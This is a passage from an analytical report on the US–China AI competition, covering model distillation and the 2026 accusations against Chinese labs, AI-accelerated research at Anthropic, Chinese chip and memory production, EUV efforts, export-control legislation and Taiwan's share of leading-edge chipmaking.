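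A third method, group relative policy optimisation, reduces the computing power needed to train a model by trial and error. The usual technique uses a second large model to estimate how good an answer will be. DeepSeek instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares the scores. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, and two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are right, the average score is 0.25. Each right answer is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below, and the program adjusts the model to make answers like the right ones more likely.

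Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and its speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵. But Epoch AI does not expect developers with little compute to keep inventing more than those with more compute. Testing new ideas also takes compute, and OpenAI and Google developed the modern language model, scaling laws and reasoning models.

### Researchers, trade secrets and stolen weights

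People carry methods from one company to another. Yao Shunyu took his experience at OpenAI to Tencent, but researchers are mostly drawn to the United States. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. China still has many researchers at home. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cites a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at a major AI conference in 2025, of whom 41 per cent worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States.

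Theft would be a faster route. Mahmood listed traditional economic espionage alongside newer methods in testimony to a House committee in April 2026. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data-centre software. Such secrets help run large clusters, but they don't give the developer a model. Stealing a model's weights would immediately cut the thief's lag to the age of that model. The lag would then start growing again, because the thief would lack the team, data and chips needed to build a successor.

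### How distillation works

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer collects many questions and a stronger model's answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them, and trains its own model to predict those answers token by token. The developer's model learns patterns of reasoning that the stronger model's developer used a lot of compute to produce. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

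DeepSeek's work with Qwen models shows how much a model can learn from a stronger model's answers. On a competition mathematics test, DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 per cent. After training on R1's answers, the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. About 4 billion tokens are enough for this kind of training, compared with the trillions used in a full training run.

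Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks but worse elsewhere, especially where they have to recall many facts. Lambert, who works on open models, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation helps most near the start of the later stages of training, when it gives a model a first grasp of a new field such as research-level physics. The developer then has to use its own compute for long training by trial and error. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best one to distill from.

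### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*).

The White House took up the complaint on 23 April in a memorandum by the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The memorandum, quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Kratsios promised to share information with companies and help them coordinate their defences. He also acknowledged that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting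 industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). On 22 April, a House committee had approved a bill that would create a public list of offenders and allow sanctions against them. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the administration's plan would frighten Chinese developers.

The figures then grew. In June, Anthropic told senators that operators linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude since April (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*, 2026). By September, according to EconoTimes, it had counted more than 151 million for Alibaba between May and July, and another 23 million for Moonshot. The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so Anthropic must have found many more accounts after June or seen a large surge in July. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity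 agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' claims "groundless and legally unsound", and Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). Other Chinese replies focus more on American motives than on the accounts. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said the whole industry uses distillation and the Americans wanted to "kick away the ladder". A commentary from Fudan University describes the White House memorandum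 as a new round of technology controls, prompted by unease about Chinese open-source models.

Tian is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't address the charge that Chinese developers used fake accounts and broke terms of service. The American companies have published evidence of how often Chinese developers queried their models. That evidence doesn't show how much the queries improved the Chinese models.

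### How much distillation contributes

Epoch AI has the closest thing to an independent estimate. From several distilled models, which it calls patchy evidence, it guesses that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times what DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen needed, so a lack of data probably didn't hold MiniMax back.

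Researchers who build models tend to give lower estimates of how much distillation helps. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, considers it useful for getting a model started on reasoning but "far from being the primary driver of progress" for Chinese developers, and does not expect them to suffer greatly without it. Lambert thinks its effect is shrinking as trial-and-error training accounts for more of a model's final ability, and notes that Kimi K3 probably came too early to learn anything from Anthropic's Fable 5. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending distillation would set labs back temporarily. It expects this to affect mostly independent companies, since giants such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

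The measured lag of about seven months doesn't show how much distillation helps trailing developers. With a tenfold compute gap and g = 3, the lag would be 10 months without distillation and about 5 months if distillation cut the compute needed to a third. The measured lag lies between the two. But with g = 10, the lag would be 7 months without distillation. The high estimates of g may also include some distillation already, because the low-compute models behind them may have learned from stronger ones.

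A better test is under way. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic reported in October that its new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data to collect. Models trained on earlier data will keep appearing for some months, so the effect should show most clearly in Chinese releases in 2027. It will be hard to separate from the effect of the November rule on rented data centres, which comes into force at almost the same time. Anthropic also can't shut everyone out, because AI companies have to weigh preventing misuse against easy access to their products, as Toner (2026) told a Senate committee.

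### Anthropic's plan for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, describes two possible worlds. In one, the US government has stopped distillation and the evasion of export controls. The United States leads by 12 to 24 months, so China matches the new American models of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030. In the other, the US government has not acted, and cheap Chinese models and data centres spread through poorer countries.

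To reach the first world, Anthropic wants more money for enforcement, tighter controls on foreign data centres and chip-making tools, a law stating that distillation attacks are illegal, and support for American AI exports. It cites a study in which stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times China's compute. At a little over three months for each doubling, that advantage would give America a lead of about 11 months, close to the bottom of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lead would require an advantage of well over 100-fold, so the projected compute advantage doesn't explain the upper figure by itself. Anthropic suggests that more compute also leads to better methods, and increasingly to AI that improves AI.

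Anthropic also has a financial interest in a law against distillation, which would protect the product its investors are paying for. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well the company can defend its lead against Chinese competitors, an important question for anyone buying its shares.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, attacks the paper's premises in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He notes that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that the company has now moved the date to 2028. If the real effects are ten years away, the drawbacks of the controls matter more, because China will have had time to build its own chip supply.

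Ding's larger objection is that national power depends on how widely a country uses a technology. Ding has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies, including electricity, and found that armies and economies took decades to absorb them. Anthropic, by contrast, expects a military to deploy new AI abilities "in weeks, not years". Ding thinks the United States is well placed in this slower contest because Chinese businesses adopt new technology less readily. For example, they use cloud computing at half the American rate.

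Anthropic partly agrees with Ding. It calls the most capable models the most important front, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and more widely. Anthropic and Ding disagree about whether China is likely to do so. Li Cheng and colleagues, who put China ahead in applications, would side with Anthropic here. But a lead in applications could consist of a few large consumer services rather than the broad use by ordinary firms that Ding measures.

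Ding's historical cases are less useful if AI starts doing the work of its own adoption, for instance by rewriting a company's software. Ding responds by citing an experiment in which OpenAI built a product without any hand-written code. The three engineers still had to reorganise their jobs and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up poor output. This is good evidence that adoption takes effort, but the engineers adjusted within months, much faster than electrification took place.

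### When AI does the research

Both sides' calculations would change if a small lead in AI made the next advance come sooner. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published the results of 11 weeks inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, but that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

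There are signs of the same thing at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Naam is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and argues from data from inside OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. Naam also argues that OpenAI's models improved more slowly on these tasks between June and October than prominent forecasts implied. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of an imminent explosion, but the pace of progress could still double.

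However, a leader that moves faster does not necessarily increase its lead in time. If a follower takes six months to repeat each thing the leader does, faster progress by both widens the gap in ability but leaves the lag at six months.

The lag in months grows only if the leader's tools help the leader more than similar tools later help the follower. The most likely reason they would is that the leader has more chips, which a company needs to run thousands of AI researchers and test their ideas. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), research capacity rises with the square root of compute, so a quarter of the compute gives half the capacity. Knowledge in the model also spreads faster when the gap is wider.

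A rough calculation on the same principles shows how much each factor could change the lag. With a tenth of the leader's compute, a follower's own research would run at about a third of the leader's speed. If the leader gains 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the follower gains 4.4 by itself and has to copy another 9.6 to hold a lag of seven months. Doubling the pace of research for both would leave the lag unchanged. If the leader's AI sped up its research so much that the follower's own research was negligible by comparison, the lag would settle at about 10 months. Halving the rate of all copying would instead raise it to 14 months, and both changes together would raise it to about 20 months. Anthropic's upper figure is therefore conceivable, but only if AI-driven research puts the leader far ahead of China and the flow of knowledge to China also falls sharply. Even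 then, the gap would take years to widen fully.

So far, trailing developers have got comparable tools fairly soon. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months behind on average in 2026, while Anthropic was speeding up. Ruberry reports that by the end of September, less than six months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled its Mythos model in hacking. Chinese researchers can also use American models directly, as Anthropic complains in *2028*.

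But these comparisons use public models. METR's evidence includes three stronger models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released when the report came out. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi grants that the public models alone could instead suggest a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. If American companies increasingly keep their best models for their own research, Chinese developers won't be able to distil them or use them as tools, and public scores won't show the wider gap until those models or their successors are released.

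## How far China can make its own advanced chips

Copying methods and distilling models reduces the number of chips Chinese developers need, but they still need a great many, and the foreign supply has become unreliable. Yao Shunyu of Tencent counts lithography among China's main bottlenecks. Chen's *China is closing in on US technology lead despite constraints* nevertheless reports that Yao saw a high likelihood of a Chinese firm leading the world in AI within three to five years. That is stronger than the "could" in eWeek's account. If Chen's wording is right, Yao disagrees with Justin Lin's estimate of 20 per cent or less.

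China has companies at every step of the supply chain. Huawei designs the Ascend processors, the foundry SMIC manufactures them, CXMT and XMC make memory, and state-backed firms build chip-making machines. The chain is weakest in lithography, where Chinese machines can't yet replace ASML's, and in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese companies make only in small amounts.

### How SMIC manages without EUV

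SMIC prints its finest layers with immersion DUV machines, which shine deep-ultraviolet light through a film of water. The closest spacing of lines that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

spacing = 2k × wavelength / aperture

where the aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k depends on the process and can't fall below 0.25. An immersion machine has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35. With k at 0.28, it can print lines 80 nanometres apart. An EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, gets down to about 23.

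A foundry without EUV can make lines spaced 40 nanometres centre to centre by multiple patterning, which means printing every second line, etching the pattern, and then printing the remaining lines in the gaps. The exposures must be aligned very precisely. If the lines and gaps are both meant to be 20 nanometres wide and the second exposure lands 4 nanometres off, one gap shrinks to 16 nanometres and the next grows to 24. Larger errors make neighbouring lines touch.

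The extra exposures also take up machine time. A machine that makes 120,000 exposures a month can process 4,000 wafers if each needs 30 exposures, but only 3,000 if each needs 40. Each exposure also requires more etching and cleaning, which can cause defects. If each extra round of these steps spoiled 1 per cent of the chips, 30 extra rounds would leave 74 per cent of them usable.

Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, has a large effect on the cost of each working chip. In an example with invented figures, a wafer holds 60 chips, about as many as fit if each is as large as a machine can print. At a yield of 70 per cent, 42 chips work, and at 30 per cent, 18 do. If the wafer costs $10,000 in both cases, each working chip costs $238 at the higher yield and $556 at the lower one. If multiple patterning raises the cost of the low-yield wafer to $13,000, each working chip costs $722,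 about three times as much as at the higher yield.

SMIC keeps its real yields secret, but Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process gives substantially fewer good chips per wafer than TSMC's equivalents. Huawei seems to have responded by using smaller dies (pieces of silicon), which are less likely to contain a defect. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 910C had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400. If defects fall evenly across the wafer and 30 per cent of the larger dies work, about 48 per cent of the smaller ones will.

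Smaller dies also do less computing. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out in December 2025 that the 950 would have less processing power than the 910C it replaces. It suggested that SMIC was struggling and that most 910Cs contained TSMC dies, of which Huawei had illicitly obtained nearly three million in 2023 and 2024. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that only a fraction of the 950's dies and memory stacks meet the target specification. Huawei sells the chip in many versions, pairing weaker processors with weaker memory, so that it can still use dies that fall short.

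SMIC has still made progress. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's newest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. A teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with N+3 found that density was still improving but that the chip remained significantly less efficient than foreign chips (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

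### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would equal about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, enough to fill eleven data centres the size of Horinger. Nvidia is expected to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power. At the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favourable to Huawei, the share is 6 per cent.

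Huawei compares much better with Nvidia by number of chips, with one for every four of Nvidia's. The rest of the gap exists because Huawei's chips are slower. Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, almost seven times the Ascend 950's 2 quadrillion. On 8-bit operations, the 950 is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Huawei's lower prices make up for some of the performance gap. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT, the version with faster memory, costs $20,000 and that Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar, but the two chips provide the same memory speed per dollar.

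Epoch AI expects the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips to grow to 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei has since said, in September 2026, that its Ascend 960, with twice the performance of the 950, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*. If the 17.5 refers to the 950, as seems likely from the numbers, the 960 would cut the ratio to about nine until Nvidia's next chip arrives. An early launch doesn't guarantee large volumes, though. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up with demand.

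### Why memory limits output more than SMIC does

A rough calculation suggests that SMIC's low yields don't explain the shortage. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which need 2.14 million dies. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of that size, so at a yield of 30 per cent Huawei would need about 4,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, and concluded that the foundry would no longer be the bottleneck. The Ascend 950 would take only about 7 per cent of that capacity, though Huawei's phone processors and other customers' chips also need it.

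Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the tighter limit. A fault in the stacking can ruin good memory dies, and the best Chinese HBM is two generations behind the frontier.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | an old stock of Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
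| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Only 16 per cent of these chips have Chinese HBM. Half of the chips have no HBM, so they read memory more slowly. The 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes a second, so it takes about 62 milliseconds to read 100 gigabytes of parameters, compared with 21 for an H200. Huawei sells it mainly for processing users' prompts, which takes a lot of calculation but depends less on memory speed. The stock of Samsung memory will probably run out this year.

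Chinese HBM production is growing fast. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but over the same period its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying these advantages shows that in 2028 Nvidia would produce about 99 times as much compute as Huawei could with Chinese HBM alone. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would have eleven times as much memory and could reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

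The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar result before most of the 2026 data existed. It estimated that even if Huawei made four million chips in 2027, its output would be about 2 per cent of Nvidia's. The council supports export controls, which may have influenced its estimate, but Epoch AI's separate count of memory supplies supports the same conclusion.

### DeepSeek's chips in daily use

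On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, and it published the software that runs them. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from a two-hour period that DeepSeek chose. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens. The first token of an answer typically appeared after 277 milliseconds, and the rest followed at about 138 tokens a second. DeepSeek had saved most of the input from earlier requests, which reduced the chips' work.

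At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, an Ascend 950DT brings in about 118 yuan of revenue an hour, roughly 37 per cent of what an unnamed competing chip does, according to DeepSeek figures reported in Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* identifies the competitor as an Nvidia Blackwell-generation chip. DeepSeek didn't say what either chip costs to buy or run, so the figures don't show which one is more profitable.

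Huawei's 950DT has 17 per cent of a Blackwell chip's peak calculating speed but earns 37 per cent as much. Memory speed explains much of the difference between those figures, because the 950DT reads its memory half as fast as the Blackwell. Estimates in H100-equivalents therefore understate how useful Huawei's newest chips are for serving users. They are a better guide for training, which depends more on calculating speed.

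The difference matters because most of the Chinese chips in active use are serving users. Each Ascend chip used this way can free an Nvidia chip for research, so Chinese developers could gain from Huawei's chips even if they never trained a frontier model on them. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

SMIC can't keep adding exposures indefinitely, so China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype early that year. The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus.

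In an EUV machine, a laser hits molten tin 50,000 times a second and turns it into a plasma that gives off extreme-ultraviolet light. Mirrors focus the light, because lenses would absorb it. By December 2025 the Chinese prototype was producing the light but had not made a working chip. Its optics were the main problem, as the team could not obtain mirrors like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. Some of the other parts came from old ASML machines and second-hand dealers.

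The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Mass production would come later. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines came in 2019. China should need less time, because it knows that the technology works and has people who helped build it. If it took half of ASML's 18 years, it would reach commercial production in 2034.

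In July 2026 Reuters still described the EUV machine as years from production, but it reported that a state-owned company in Shanghai, Aishengna, had begun producing immersion DUV machines, which use older technology (Potkin, *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*). About five were planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong were due to receive the first machines, which needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase objected that a handful of machines is little evidence of yield, precision and reliability over thousands of wafers.

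The historian Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, makes much the same objection. In a Washington Post interview that Infobae summarises, he said that building a few DUV machines is a long way from mastering an industry that ASML perfected over decades. A factory needs machines that run steadily with few errors, specialised suppliers and years of experience, and money alone can't buy these quickly. Miller also doubts that SMIC can match TSMC's technology or volume in the most advanced processes. These are good reasons to expect a long delay between a first EUV chip and a useful supply, but they don't rule out a first chip by 2030.

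### Forecasts for 2030

Epoch AI expects SMIC's processes to be no denser than the equivalent of 5 nanometres until at least the end of the decade. It expects Chinese-made advanced lithography machines to arrive only after 2030. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be about 20 per cent denser than N+3. TSMC will move to its 1.6-nanometre process by 2028 and its 1.4-nanometre process by 2029, keeping its density at roughly twice SMIC's throughout.

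Metaculus forecasters were far more optimistic in 2024, giving a 98 per cent chance that a Chinese plant would reach volume production at 5 nanometres or below before 2030, 81 per cent for 3 nanometres and 28 per cent for 2 nanometres. Only about ten people seem to have taken part. Process names may account for some of the difference, since SMIC could call a process "3 nanometre" without matching TSMC's density. If the forecasters meant a process equivalent to TSMC's, 81 per cent looks much too high, because China would need either EUV machines in regular use by 2029 or many more exposures per layer.

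Huawei hopes to get around the limit by stacking layers of transistors, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This would fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. Epoch AI expects Ascend chips to use it in 2030, two years after Nvidia starts stacking much denser layers from TSMC.

Forecasts of volume differ even more than those of density. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to reach 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports a goal of 100,000 within about two years and half a million by 2030. Other Chinese foundries will add a little. According to the Russian news site CNews (2026), Reuters reported in March 2026 that Hua Hong was preparing to make 7-nanometre chips in Shanghai with Huawei's help, starting with a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year. The half-million goal requires a sixfold increase in three years from SemiAnalysis's 2027 forecast,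 and SMIC would need many more lithography machines.

### What the MATCH Act would change

For now, most of those machines would have to come from ASML. As introduced in April 2026, the MATCH Act would have banned sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China and placed near-total restrictions on SMIC, CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It would have given the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt equivalent rules before Washington imposed its own on their companies.

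The servicing clause could have had the fastest effect. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. American toolmakers are no longer allowed to service advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still are, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. Analysts at Bernstein thought the original bill could freeze China's advanced chipmaking at its current level and make maintenance almost impossible, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*.

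Congress has since softened that clause. Eastland reports that on 3 December the last of the required committee chairs approved a version under which foreign companies would need American permission to service restricted tools. If the bill becomes law with the annual defence act, its effect on existing factories will depend on how many permits officials grant.

A strict version of the law would keep SMIC from reaching its 2030 goal unless Aishengna's machines improved very quickly. It would affect Ascend production less in the short term, because those chips need only a small part of SMIC's present capacity. Restrictions on CXMT would matter more, since Huawei's output in 2028 depends on how much HBM CXMT can add. The law might also come too late to stop some purchases. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, and 150 days of negotiation would give Chinese factories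 time to order more. Beijing has threatened countermeasures, which regulations from April allow, according to The Straits Times.

### Which forecast depends more on Chinese factories

Up to 2030, Chinese production affects the capability gap more than it affects Taiwan's share of leading-edge chips, though its effect on the gap is still small. Huawei's 2026 output is about a fifth of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress counts for China. If each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months, losing that output would put Chinese models about one more month behind. The effect will grow if foreign supply falls sharply. If Chinese companies supply nearly 90 per cent of the country's AI processors in 2028, as UBS expects, halving their output would eventually add almost three months to the gap.

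More Chinese production would hardly change Taiwan's share of leading-edge chips, because SMIC makes nothing comparable to TSMC's 3- and 2-nanometre processes and probably won't before 2030. It would have a larger effect on Taiwan's share of all chips below 10 nanometres. If Taiwan made 600,000 of the million sub-10-nanometre wafers produced outside China each month, adding 100,000 Chinese wafers would lower its share from 60 to 55 per cent, and adding 500,000 would lower it to 40. Few of the extra wafers would have to be for AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025, so SMIC could take much of this broader market with phone processors while Huawei was still waiting for memory for its AI chips.

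## Why Taiwan makes most leading-edge chips, and what could lower its share

Published figures for Taiwan's share of chipmaking range from 44 to more than 90 per cent. All of them may be right, because they differ in which processes they include, whether they classify factories by location or owner, and whether they count wafers or money.

### Location, ownership and process

TSMC took 72.5 per cent of the revenue of the world's contract chipmakers in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported by Focus Taiwan. Three smaller Taiwanese foundries bring Taiwan's share to about 78 per cent, based on first-quarter figures in *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a Taiwanese government compendium. TSMC's share has risen every year since 2022, when it was 55 per cent. Zeng (2026), of the market research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have only 44 per cent in 2026 of a more broadly defined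 market, which includes packaging companies and firms such as Intel that manufacture their own chips.

These figures all count wafers from TSMC's Arizona plant as Taiwanese, so they are a poor guide to questions about location, such as LEAP's. Van Gerven reports a TrendForce estimate that 46 per cent of the world's foundry capacity, across all processes, was located in Taiwan in 2023. Taiwan's share of revenue is much higher than its share of capacity because wafers made with new processes sell for several times as much as those made with old ones. TSMC attributed 77 per cent of its wafer revenue to processes of 7 nanometres and below in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* finds that mainland China is gaining capacity share from Taiwan and everyone else, but that count includes old processes,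 where China is strongest.

TSMC's accounts allow a rough estimate of Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip sales. The 3- and 2-nanometre processes brought in 33 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter, or about $12–13 billion, and TSMC made all of those wafers in Taiwan. Samsung's foundry business, the second largest in the world, sold $3.2 billion of chips from all its processes in the previous quarter. Even if all of those chips were leading-edge, Taiwan would have about four fifths of the two companies' leading-edge sales. Samsung makes many older chips, so Taiwan's share is probably nearer 90 per cent. Counting Intel's newest processors would lower it somewhat, but Intel makes them mostly for itself, so they hardly appear in foundry sales.

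DW credits TSMC with making over 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. An even narrower count, limited to 2-nanometre products on sale in spring 2026, would misleadingly put Taiwan's share at zero. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre-class products on the market in the first quarter of that year, while TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) did not expect the first device with a 2-nanometre TSMC chip until the third.

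### Why production concentrated in Taiwan

A 2-nanometre plant costs $25–35 billion to build and equip, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026). TSMC sells more than that in a single quarter. Samsung's foundry business sold $12.6 billion of chips in all of 2025, no more than about half the cost of one plant.

A leading-edge chip plant has to run near capacity to recover its cost. Suppose a plant costs $30 billion and makes 30,000 wafers a month for five years, or 1.8 million wafers. Each wafer must bring in about $16,700 to cover the cost of the plant alone. If customers order only half as many, each must bring in twice that. TSMC can fill its plants because it serves nearly every company that needs the newest process. A smaller competitor with unused capacity has to charge more or accept a loss.

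Volume also improves yields. Engineers find the causes of defects by examining finished wafers, so the company that makes the most wafers usually learns fastest. As an illustration, assume that the number of defects per square centimetre falls by a fifth every time a company doubles the number of wafers it has made. A company that has made eight times as many wafers as its competitor then has about half as many defects. If defects fall at random, the share of working chips is

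yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

If the leader has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and its competitor has 0.2, then 90 per cent of the leader's phone-sized chips (one square centimetre) work, compared with 82 per cent of the competitor's. For large AI processors of eight square centimetres, the yields are 45 and 20 per cent. The same lead in learning makes little difference for phone chips, but it means the competitor gets less than half as many working large AI processors from each wafer as the leader does. This helps explain why production of AI chips is even more concentrated in Taiwan than that of advanced chips in general.

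Customers can't easily test whether another foundry would do better than TSMC. A chip designer has to learn the new process, make test chips and reserve capacity. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in July that he estimates this takes about five years. Wei has an interest in making a switch sound difficult, but a design for one foundry's process does need extensive rework for another's.

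The designer also has to show the foundry its most valuable secrets. TSMC sells no processors of its own, whereas Samsung and Intel compete with some of the companies they want as customers. Haver Analytics lists TSMC's record of protecting customers' designs among the reasons for Taiwan's dominance, along with early specialisation and rapid growth.

Suppliers and engineers have settled around Taiwan's chip plants. Nvidia's Rubin system relies on 150 partners there, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. TSMC's Arizona plant has a thinner network, so a failure at one supplier can do more damage. In 2025 a power cut at a company that supplied the plant with gases stopped production for several hours, and TSMC had to scrap several thousand wafers. The Russian trade site MForum reports that the plant's quarterly profit fell by 99 per cent.

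Packaging keeps AI chips in Taiwan even when the wafers could come from elsewhere. Wei said in July that a shortage of packaging capacity at TSMC was limiting customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's competing technique because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its target for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate packaging to 125,000 wafers a month. Taiwan's position is weaker in ordinary packaging and testing. *Taiwan at the Core* reports that Taiwanese companies' share of the ten largest firms' revenue fell from 56 to 54 per cent in 2024, while Chinese companies' share rose from 26 to 28.5 per cent.

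### TSMC in Arizona and Japan

TSMC announced its first Arizona plant, a $12 billion project, in 2020. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026), the plan has since grown to $265 billion for ten chip plants, two packaging plants and a research centre. President Trump attended the ground-breaking for the fifth phase on 4 December 2026.

| Plant | Process | Volume production | Status in December 2026 |
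|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona 1 | 4 nanometres | since late 2024 | running |
| Arizona 2 | 3 nanometres | third quarter of 2027 | building finished, machines going in |
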